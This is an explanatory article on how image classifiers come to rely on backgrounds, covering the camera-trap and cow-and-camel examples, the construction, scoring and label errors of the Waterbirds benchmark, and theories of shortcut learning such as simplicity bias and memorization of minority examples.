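# Waterbirds, cows on beaches and other tests of whether image classifiers rely on the background

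## Cows, camels and the problem they illustrate

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "cow", from a fixed list. Its developers train a neural network on thousands of correctly labeled photographs instead of writing rules for recognizing cows. The training procedure adjusts the network until its answers match most of the labels, but the labels don't indicate which part of a picture they refer to. Since most photographs of cows also show grass, a network can get most of them right by responding to the grass, and the mistake stays hidden until someone tests the network on a cow standing somewhere else. Researchers have built a series of datasets to expose this failure and many training methods to prevent it.

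The usual example is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) includes three photographs of cows, each with the five labels ranked highest by ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with 0.99 confidence, followed by "no person" and "mammal". For a cow on a beach, it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, of another cow near water, "mammal" ranked second, but "cow" was again missing from the top five.

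Beery and colleagues offered this as an illustration and introduced it with the word "anecdotally". Three photographs cannot give an error rate, and the cow's size and pose may vary between them along with the scenery. The service attaches many tags to a scene instead of choosing one class. Its tags for the beach were correct, and a list of five does not show whether "cow" came sixth. Retellings make stronger claims. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites the paper for the unqualified statement that a network does not classify a cow on a beach correctly, and for the claim that such failures reveal "grass" as the network's predictor for "cow". Showing that the network uses grass this way would require changing the grass while keeping the cow the same.

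### The camera-trap experiment

Beery and colleagues ran their experiment on images from camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which take a picture when they detect heat or movement. Each camera records the same rocks and bushes behind every animal, and no photographer chooses the shot. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, with labels for 15 animal classes, some single species (coyote) and some wider groups (bird). Because the cameras were all in one region, the wildlife and vegetation were much the same from camera to camera.

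The 13,553 training images came from ten locations. Some test images came from the same locations on alternate days, and the rest came from nine locations not used in training. Beery and colleagues used another location to decide when to stop training. The network was Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained it once on whole images and once on images cropped to the rectangles that annotators had drawn around each animal.

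| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 | 115% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 | 140% |

Cropping more than halved the error in both places. The gap between the two error rates shrank by about half in percentage points but grew as a ratio. If the background were the only cause of the gap, removing most of it should have narrowed the gap by both measures. The test is imperfect, though, because a rectangle around a coyote still has some desert in its corners. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) used the same images and also cut out the animal along its outline. Accuracy fell by roughly 30% at new locations with whole images and by around 15% with crops, and the paper concludes that classifiers overfit less to the location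 when the images contain fewer background pixels.

Beery and colleagues note that, besides the background, locations can differ in the type of camera, its orientation, the weather, the clutter and the frequency of each species. Some of their cameras also used infrared light, while others used a white flash. They checked a few of these alternative explanations for the loss of accuracy at new locations. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the loss. Training on more pictures from the same places raised accuracy on crops at new locations only slightly, from 80.6% with a quarter of the training images to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

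Another possibility is that the nine new locations were harder. In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) ran the two test sets through several models that had trained on none of the 20 cameras, so even the "familiar" locations were new to them. CLIP, OpenAI's general model of images and text, scored 39.14% on the familiar locations and 34.67% on the new ones. BioCLIP, a similar model for biology, scored 21.12% and 14.53%. Part of the difference that Beery and colleagues measured may therefore have nothing to do with what their network had learned about backgrounds. Training at the familiar locations still seems to widen the difference. WildCLIP, the best of the models that Santamaria and colleagues trained there, reached 91.70% at those locations and 84.47% at new ones, an 87% rise in error.

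People who work with camera traps mostly treat the background explanation as settled. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, attributes the original result largely to models exploiting the repeated scene, and describes the standard response, in which one program finds the animal and a second names the species from the crop alone. The 2018 results already favored this two-step approach, because error at new places rose by about 30% for programs that only had to locate animals, compared with 115% for those that named species from whole images.

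The difficulty persists. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2 at 546 cameras without training it on those sites. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162, even though the model received cropped images and a list of the species to expect. They also found that backgrounds and species at a single fixed camera shift over the months. Beery and colleagues had encountered the same shifts, and alternated training and test days so that seasonal changes would not affect their comparison.

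### Green for cow, beige for camel

The camels come from a hypothetical example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A network learns to tell cows from camels using pictures of cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts. It then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has used "a simple cheat", labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

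The passage about cows and camels opens with the words "As a thought experiment", and Arjovsky and colleagues did not train a network on either animal. It reads like a report of a real experiment, with puzzled researchers and a citation of the previous year's beach figure. Their actual experiments used synthetic numbers and handwritten digits. In the digit task, the network had to decide whether a digit was below five. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit could predict the label only 75% of the time. They then colored the digits red or green. The color agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

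A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below chance, while one that saw the same digits in gray scored 73.0% on the test set. The first network had learned something like "green means cow", but the training sets were deliberately designed so that color predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. The paper's proposed method, invariant risk minimization, looks for features whose link to the label stays the same across several training sets. The cow and camel story doesn't show whether a network trained on real cows and camels would rely that heavily on the landscape.

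### The vocabulary

The story of the cows and camels is useful for defining terms. Suppose the training set has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and 95% of each animal's photographs show it in its usual landscape.

The *class* is the answer the network should give, cow or camel. An *attribute* is a property of the image other than its class, here the landscape, grass or sand. A *group* is all the images with the same class and attribute, so two classes and two landscapes make four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the *majority groups*, with 475 images each. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the *minority groups*, with 25 each. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used this scheme for Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water and land, and much later work has kept it.

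A *core feature*, such as a camel's hump, is part of the animal and indicates its class wherever it appears. A *spurious feature* predicts the class in the training data but not in the data later used to test the model. Grass is therefore spurious only relative to the test data. Cows do live on grass, so it is a good clue for a classifier that will only see pictures from the same farms. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past.

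*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, larger the worse the prediction, and training looks for the network settings θ that make the average penalty over all *n* training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its class and *f* the network. The formula doesn't include the attribute and counts every picture equally, so 25 cows on sand have little influence compared with 475 on grass. A network might learn a rule that uses only the landscape, or one that uses only the animal. The second rule gets one picture in ten wrong in every group, because some animals are small or half hidden.

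| Group | Training images | Landscape rule | Animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

If the penalty simply counts mistakes, ERM prefers the landscape rule. A test set with the same proportions would confirm the choice. The last row tells the two rules apart. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies least well:

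$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g}\; P\big(f(x) = y \,\big|\, \text{the example belongs to group } g\big)$$

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) express the score as the highest error in any group, which is equivalent to the lowest accuracy in any group. Computing the score requires *group labels*, annotations that identify the group each test picture belongs to.

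Real networks need not choose between the landscape and the animal, and a formula from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, makes it possible to see how the two combine. They treat an image as a set of core features plus an attribute *a*, and split the probability of a class into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

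The first factor is the evidence from the animal, the second is the evidence from the landscape, and the third is the frequency of the class. In the invented training set, sand lies behind 5% of the cows and 95% of the camels. If we divide the formula for "cow" by the formula for "camel", and assume that the landscape does not depend on how the individual animal looks, a sandy background multiplies the odds of "cow" by 5/95, or 1/19. The animal's features must then favor "cow" by more than 19 to 1 for the classifier to choose it. A clear view of a cow can provide that much evidence, but a blurred one may not. So a classifier can give the background exactly the weight its training data justify and recognize most cows on beaches, yet still do worse on them than on cows in fields. This failure is milder than the one in the thought experiment, but either could cause low worst-group accuracy.

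### Rare backgrounds and unseen ones

A *distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used or tested on, which are then called *out of distribution*. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In subpopulation shift, every kind of example in the test data also occurs in training, but in different proportions. The 25 cows on sand are such a case, since the network trains on these few and the test measures how well it classifies cows on sand when they count for more. In domain generalization, the test data come from sources absent from training. One of the paper's examples is photos from camera traps at new locations, and a cow in snow would also qualify if no training picture showed snow.

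The two kinds of shift call for different scores and different remedies. When the proportions of known groups change, Koh and colleagues judge a model by its worst result over those groups. When the test data come from unseen sources, they usually take the average over the new data. A training method can give extra weight to 25 pictures of cows on sand, but it has nothing to weight when there are none. Yang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between spurious correlation and attribute generalization, where an attribute is missing from training but present at test time. They consider attribute generalization harder and more common in real data. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction can be unclear when a source is present in training but extremely rare.

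The founding examples differ in whether the network has seen the test background during training. The camera-trap study tests backgrounds that the network has never seen. In the thought experiment, most cows stood in pastures, so a few may have stood elsewhere. Its test picture shows a beach, which is neither pasture nor desert but shares the desert's color. A network could fail on it because it had learned to associate sand with camels, or because it had never learned to recognize a cow without grass. Waterbirds removes that ambiguity because every combination of bird and background in its test set also occurs in its training set.

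## How Waterbirds is built and scored

Sagawa and colleagues made each of the 11,788 pictures in Waterbirds by cutting a bird out of one photograph and pasting it onto another. This let them choose how often each kind of bird appeared against each kind of background.

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species label and a segmentation mask, which marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues first sorted the species into two classes. Their waterbirds are eleven kinds of seabird (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and six kinds they called waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon). Every other species counts as a landbird.

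They then used the mask to cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's official division into training and test photographs. They also set aside a random 20% of the training photographs as a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings while they develop a method. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the size of every group in the three sets:

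| Group | Training | Share of training set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Later descriptions of the dataset are sometimes wrong. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the test set as balanced across all combinations of bird and background, but it has 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird. The training counts are also easy to assign to the wrong groups. Readers can check them because the minority group should be 5% of its class (184 of the 3,682 landbirds and 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds).

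The training, validation and test sets together contain as many images as CUB, so each CUB bird appears only once, on one background. The test set's waterbirds on land are different birds from its waterbirds on water, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the background less precisely than moving one bird from a lake to a forest would.

### A rule that reads only the background

On Waterbirds, the equivalent of the landscape rule for cows and camels is to answer "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for forest. This rule classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, so it again scores 95.0% on average and 0% on its worst group. A classifier that always answers "landbird" averages 76.8% and also scores 0% on its worst group, so a worst-group score of 0% does not show that a classifier uses the background.

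Sagawa and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image network. After 300 passes through the training set with ordinary training, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A rule based only on the background type can score at most 95.0% on average, so the network must have been using the birds as well. After a single pass, its scores were 93.8% and 6.7%, much closer to the background rule's.

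The counts also make one minority group harder to classify than the other. In front of a forest, landbirds outnumber waterbirds in training by about 62 to 1. In front of water, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by about 6 to 1. The background contributes a factor of about 19 to both ratios, as it did with the cows and camels, but landbirds are 3.3 times as common overall, which raises the first ratio and lowers the second. A classifier that follows these odds needs far stronger evidence from the bird to answer "waterbird" in a forest than "landbird" on a lake.

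### The balanced test set and the reweighted average

If Sagawa and colleagues had kept the training proportions throughout, they would have had very few waterbirds on land to test on. They instead divided each class equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. The gain shows up in the standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. For a group of *n* images and a true accuracy *p*, it is

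$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Set | Waterbirds on land | Effect of one image on the group's accuracy | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, as built | 133 | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Validation, with training proportions | about 13 | 7.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Test, as built | 642 | 0.16 points | 1.2 points |
| Test, with training proportions | about 64 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points |

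Balancing has a side effect. A plain average over the test set gives half its weight to the unusual pairings, so it no longer estimates accuracy on new data that resemble the training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy in each group separately and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{4795}\,\text{accuracy}_g$$

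Waterbirds on land have a weight of only 1.2% in the average, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers a network's average accuracy by less than half a point. This is how the same network can have an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The background rule scores 95.0% on the test set with these weights and 50.0% without them. Average accuracies are therefore comparable between papers only if both use the same weights, while worst-group accuracy does not depend on the weights.

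The balanced validation set helps considerably in designing training methods. Sagawa and colleagues note that in a typical application the validation set would be a random part of the skewed training data, and they expect that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would then be harder and noisier. With group DRO, their method for training on the group with the highest loss, a designer who could see only average accuracy would have chosen settings that gave an average of 97.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% over settings that gave 93.7% and 90.5%.

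The validation set also holds more minority images than the training set, 599 against 240, and some methods use them for more than choosing settings. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) weights each training image according to how closely it resembles the validation images from the two minority groups. Such a method draws on 133 waterbirds on land beyond the 56 in the training set. Someone with only the skewed data would have to find and label more minority images before using it.

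### How precise the score is

Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies of 63.7%, 88.0% and 91.4%, with standard errors of 1.9, 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points. These errors match the binomial formula for a group of 642 images. For a group of that size, an accuracy of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 87.7% to 92.3%.

If two methods were tested on separate sets of 642 birds, a gap of up to about 3.3 points could be due to chance. Researchers test on the same birds, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, depending on how many mistakes the methods share. For example, if each method misclassifies 64 birds and half of those mistakes are on the same birds, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, and a gap smaller than about 2.4 points could still be due to chance. Calculating this for two real methods requires their answers on each image, but papers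 usually report only the totals.

Many published differences are smaller than this. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, nine training methods have worst-group accuracies between 88.5% and 90.9%, a range of about 15 birds. The two best methods that use group labels only from the validation set score 90.9% and 90.7%, a difference of about one bird. Chakraborty and colleagues report 92.5% for their method and 91.7% for its closest competitor, a difference of about five birds. Sampling error can hide the true order of methods with such similar scores. It cannot explain the gap between Jo and colleagues' nine methods and ordinary training, which scored 62.6%, and it probably doesn't explain the gap between the nine and the two weaker methods in the same table, which scored 83.8% and 86.3%.

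The "±" in these tables covers only part of the uncertainty. Jo and colleagues report ±0.3 for their own method, based on three training runs that started from different random numbers. This measures how much the result varies when the training is repeated with the same images. It leaves out the effect of which 642 birds are in the test group and which 56 are in the training group, because those stay the same in every run. Jo and colleagues also took most of the competing scores from the original papers, so differences in training setup add to the uncertainty.

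A smaller problem is that the lowest of four measured accuracies is slightly too low a score for methods that do equally well on the groups. If a method is truly 90% accurate on both minority groups, the lower of the two measurements will average about 89.5%, because either group can come out low by chance. Ordinary training is hardly affected, since it is usually much less accurate on one group than on the others.

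### Landbirds labeled as waterbirds

Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found in *MaskTune* that some landbirds in Waterbirds were mislabelled as waterbirds "because the names of the species are similar". They corrected the labels and released a new version of the dataset, but did not say how many images or which species they had relabelled.

Two other papers suggest an answer. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) counts 36 species of seabird in Waterbirds, but only 33 species in CUB fit Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) has a table that marks each CUB species as water or land, and it marks the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water. These are birds of thickets, grassland and woods. All three names contain "tern",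 so the probable cause is a program that searched the species names for "tern" and also matched "Eastern" and "Western".

Three of the 46 species in the waterbird class, or about 6.5%, are thus mislabeled. CUB has roughly 30 test photographs of each species, so a little over 40 of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land probably show landbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would be marked wrong on those images and score about 93% on this group. When the same three species appear on water, a classifier that followed the background would get credit for them. The labeling error therefore lowers worst-group accuracy and exaggerates the gap between the groups.

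How much the mislabeling lowers the score is uncertain, because the training labels contain the same mistake and a network can learn to count towhees as waterbirds. The training set has about 70 images of the three species, though probably only three or four have a land background. The best published scores are just below 93%, so wrong labels could account for a good part of the remaining error.

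Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some Places scenes already contained birds, so a picture labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed such pictures by hand. This defect also lowers the score, since a real gull behind a pasted sparrow can lead a network to answer "waterbird". Chakraborty and colleagues' examples of their own method's mistakes include several pictures of this kind, with other birds or people near the labeled bird.

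After both corrections, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% with ordinary training, and compared it with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had reported on the original data. Most of that rise probably has other causes. Even if the original network had misclassified all of the roughly 40 wrongly labeled test birds, removing them would raise 60% to only about 64%. Results from ordinary training also vary widely between laboratories. Chakraborty and colleagues obtained 76.8% without mentioning any correction to the data. Group DRO scored 89.3% on the corrected version, below the 91.4% it had reached on the original. Separating the effects of the corrections and the training setup would require running the same training on both versions.

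The original version is still in use. Jo and colleagues mention the mislabeled examples and cite the 2022 finding, but their group counts are still the original ones. About 4% of CUB's species labels are also wrong, according to *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020). These errors probably matter less here, because confusing one gull with another does not change the class.

### Other weaknesses of the dataset

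The division into waterbirds and landbirds is partly conventional. Sagawa and colleagues label CUB's kingfishers as landbirds, although many kingfishers live by rivers and catch fish. They also use the term "waterfowl" loosely. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Waterbirds* page includes loons and some grebes but describes them as "non-waterfowl". The choice of term doesn't affect the score. The borderline species probably have little effect either, because each species has the same label in training and testing. But waterbirds have no single core feature like a camel's hump. A network must learn that pelicans, puffins and mallards belong together, which is likely to be harder than telling a lake from a forest and may lower the score.

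The pictures also look unnatural. A sparrow can hover over the open sea without the branch it was sitting on, and the light on a bird may not match the light in the scene. These flaws could bias the score in either direction. Odd lighting and missing perches may make a bird harder to recognize, while a sharp outline may make it easier to find. If a mask is slightly too large, a gull pasted into a forest can keep a thin rim of its original sea, which would reveal the class and raise accuracy on the minority groups.

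The choice of scenes probably lowers the score for ordinary training. Forests and open water differ in color and texture across most of the picture, so the background is easier to recognize than in many natural photographs, where a gull may stand on a beach with grass behind it. Some backgrounds are less distinct, though. Jo and colleagues show a training image with both land and water behind the bird, and their method gives it more weight than a typical picture of open water.

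The smallest training group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images for 46 species. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, three or four of those images show landbirds. Some training methods give every group the same total weight, so each image in this group counts about 62 times as much as each image of a landbird on land. A mislabeled image, such as a meadowlark in a forest labeled "waterbird", gets the same extra weight, which probably lowers these methods' scores. A different draw of 56 birds might also change the results. *Just Train Twice* (2021) and much later work reuse the original split, so agreement between papers does not show how large that change would be.

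Pretraining raises the scores. Sagawa and colleagues started from a network with pretrained weights. Chakraborty and colleagues used one pretrained on ImageNet because earlier work had found that pretrained networks performed better, and Jo and colleagues also used one pretrained on ImageNet. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) counts 269 classes of wildlife in the standard version of ImageNet, birds among them, so such a network can tell many birds apart before it trains on Waterbirds. The 56 images therefore don't have to teach it from scratch what a waterbird looks like, and results on Waterbirds may be too optimistic for subjects that are rare in the pretraining data. ImageNet and CUB both contain photographs collected from the web, so the network may also have trained on some of the test birds in their original surroundings, which would raise the scores further.

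## Why ordinary training uses the background

A network pretrained on ImageNet can already tell many birds apart, yet after ordinary training on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy is often around 60%. One reason is that the background predicts the label well in the training set, so a classifier that ignored it could make more mistakes there. The other is how neural networks learn, though researchers disagree about which part of that process matters most.

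### The background is good evidence

If the bird's appearance and the background are independent within each class, the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds on each background determines how strong the evidence from the bird must be for an ideal classifier to choose the less common class there. In front of a forest, the classifier should answer "waterbird" only if the bird's appearance favors that label by more than about 62 to 1 (19 from the background times 3.3 from the class frequencies). In front of water, the threshold for answering "landbird" is only about 5.7 to 1.

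The accuracy lost to these thresholds depends on how much the network can tell from the bird. Suppose the logarithm of the bird evidence is normally distributed in each class, with the same spread in both. The table gives the accuracy of an ideal classifier for three levels of skill at recognizing birds. The first column is the accuracy it would reach if both classes were equally common and the background carried no information.

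| Accuracy from the bird alone | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.0% | 72.6% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 65.1% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| 99% | 92.5% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

No classifier with the same skill at recognizing birds could do better on data like the training set. The middle row is not far from the original Waterbirds network's 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. A network that misjudged about one bird in twenty could therefore score in the sixties on its worst group even if it weighed the evidence correctly. The calculation also predicts that waterbirds on land will be the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found the highest test error in that group in their 2020 paper on overparameterized models, which are large enough to fit every training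 example.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by proving a trade-off between a model's loss on data like the training set and the strength of the link between its output and the spurious feature. Some use of the background can thus improve performance as long as the correlation holds.

Real networks seem to use the background more than this reasoning justifies. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on images sampled from Waterbirds. They kept the bird's *predictivity*, or how reliably a feature indicates the training label, at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background's predictivity rose, accuracy increased on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on pictures where they disagreed. The accuracy of an ideal classifier with the same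 two features would have changed far less. The comparison somewhat favors the ideal classifier, which receives the bird as a ready-made feature, while the network has to find it among the pixels. That difficulty may be a cause of the network's excessive reliance on the background.

### Networks learn easy features first

Hermann and colleagues use the word *availability* for how easily a model can extract a feature from its input. They made the background of Waterbirds pictures less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning it gray. Each change raised accuracy on pictures with the unusual pairing of bird and background. If a gray forest is still easy to tell from a gray lake, the background indicates the class just as reliably as before, so a purely statistical account would not predict this improvement.

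Hermann and colleagues isolated the effect of size in a simpler experiment. They drew a circle and a square on each image, and the color of each shape indicated the class. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on its color more than an ideal classifier would, even if that color was a less reliable indicator than the square's. The background usually covers more of a photograph than the object does, so the same bias would make a classifier rely more on the background.

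Their theory gives a condition for when availability outweighs predictivity. It covers very wide networks with two layers, two features and several approximations. Let $a_i$ be the scale of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the distance of each class's average from the midpoint between the classes, which grows with the feature's predictivity. A network with ReLU units, the usual kind of nonlinear unit, is then more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 if

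$$a_1 \mu_1 > a_2 \mu_2$$

A feature that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04, and one that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28. The bias is therefore toward the less reliable feature if its scale is more than 24% larger. In a linear network, scale makes no difference to this measure of sensitivity. The theory predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size, because the difference first appears in a ninth-order derivative. In simulations, Hermann and colleagues induced a clear bias toward an 85% feature over a 90% one by making the 85% feature's scale 64 times larger.

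In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme preference. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. For their synthetic data, they measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes with that feature. They also built an image dataset by stacking a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

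Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on these stacked images. Replacing the photographs with random ones did not change their answers, while replacing the digits reduced the networks to guessing. One of the four scored 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were learnable. But the digits were enough for 100% accuracy, so a network had little to gain from the photographs.

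In another experiment, Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that could classify 95% of the examples correctly and many complex features that could each classify all of them. Small networks trained on only the complex features classified all new examples correctly. When the simple feature was included, the networks' accuracy was about 94% to 95%, and their answers depended on that feature alone.

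It is less clear how well this describes photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because there is no general definition of a feature. For example, nobody can count the straight pieces needed to separate puffins from sparrows. It is also open to question whether networks ignore the complex half completely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the task with digits and photographs and examined the highest-ranking components of a trained network. By this measure, networks generally did respond to the photographs. A network may therefore encode a feature that has no influence on its answers, which matters for methods that retrain only the last layer.

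Recent theory connects simplicity to the amount of data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. They measure a rule by its total length, which is the length of its description plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels from it. On Waterbirds, the background rule misclassifies 240 of the 4,795 training images, which would take about 1,370 bits to correct. A rule based on the bird with an error rate of 1% would need about 390 bits of corrections. The bird rule therefore has the shorter total only if its description is less than about 990 bits longer than the background rule's. With ten times as many images in the same proportions, that limit would be about 9,900 bits. More data can therefore move a learner from the background to the bird even if the correlation stays at 95%. Kasetty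 and colleagues also identify cases where more data does harm because it makes the learner favor a complex but unreliable feature. They confirmed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark.

After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, the original network's scores were close to those of a rule that uses only the background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a network, that the spurious feature dominates early training if it is frequent and stronger than the core feature. But a preference for easy features explains the scores after the first pass better than it explains why worst-group accuracy was still only 60% after 300 passes.

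### Large networks can memorize the exceptions

After enough training, a large network classifies all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly. It could do so by learning what waterbirds look like, or by memorizing those 56 images. Sagawa and colleagues built a toy model to study the choice. The label *y* and the attribute *a* are each +1 or −1, and they agree in the majority groups. Every example has one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* noise features:

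$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I_N\right)$$

The core feature is noisy, with a variance of at least 1, and the spurious feature has almost no noise. The noise features are unrelated to the label, but if *N* is large, each example's noise values are practically unique, and a linear classifier can use them to recognize that example.

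Suppose the classifier gives the spurious feature a weight of 1 and the core feature a weight of 0. Let +1 stand for waterbirds and for water. A waterbird on land has the label +1 but a spurious value of about −1, so its score is about −1 and the classifier gets it wrong. Training can correct this by adding weight along that image's own noise values until its score rises by 2, to about +1. Each image's noise values form a long random vector, and such vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the added weight hardly changes the score of any other image. After the same correction for every minority image, the training error is zero. A new waterbird on land has noise values that match none of the memorized ones, so its score stays near −1 and the classifier labels it a landbird.

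The classifier could also have used the core feature and memorized the examples for which that feature is misleading. With a variance of 1, the core feature has the wrong sign in 16% of all examples. In a training set the size of Waterbirds, that would mean memorizing about 760 images instead of 240. Memorizing takes weight, and ordinary training of a linear classifier tends toward the solution with the smallest weights that still classifies every training example by a fixed margin. Sagawa and colleagues proved bounds on the squared size of the weights in the two cases, where the γ's are constants:

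$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

The weight norm needed to fit the training data using the spurious feature grows with the number of minority examples, while the norm needed using the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set. If the minority is small enough, the spurious solution has the smaller norm. The formal theorem applies only when the minority makes up at most one in 2,001 examples. If there are also enough noise features, it guarantees an error of at least two thirds on the worst group. The simulations show a similar pattern with a 10% minority.

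Sagawa and colleagues trained linear classifiers of different sizes on Waterbirds, using random combinations of features from a fixed network. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every size. A common remedy is to give the small groups extra weight. With that weight, the best classifier used only 90 combinations and had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while classifiers large enough to reach zero training error had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. So memorization explains why the remedy fails in large models, but not why ordinary training also fails in small ones.

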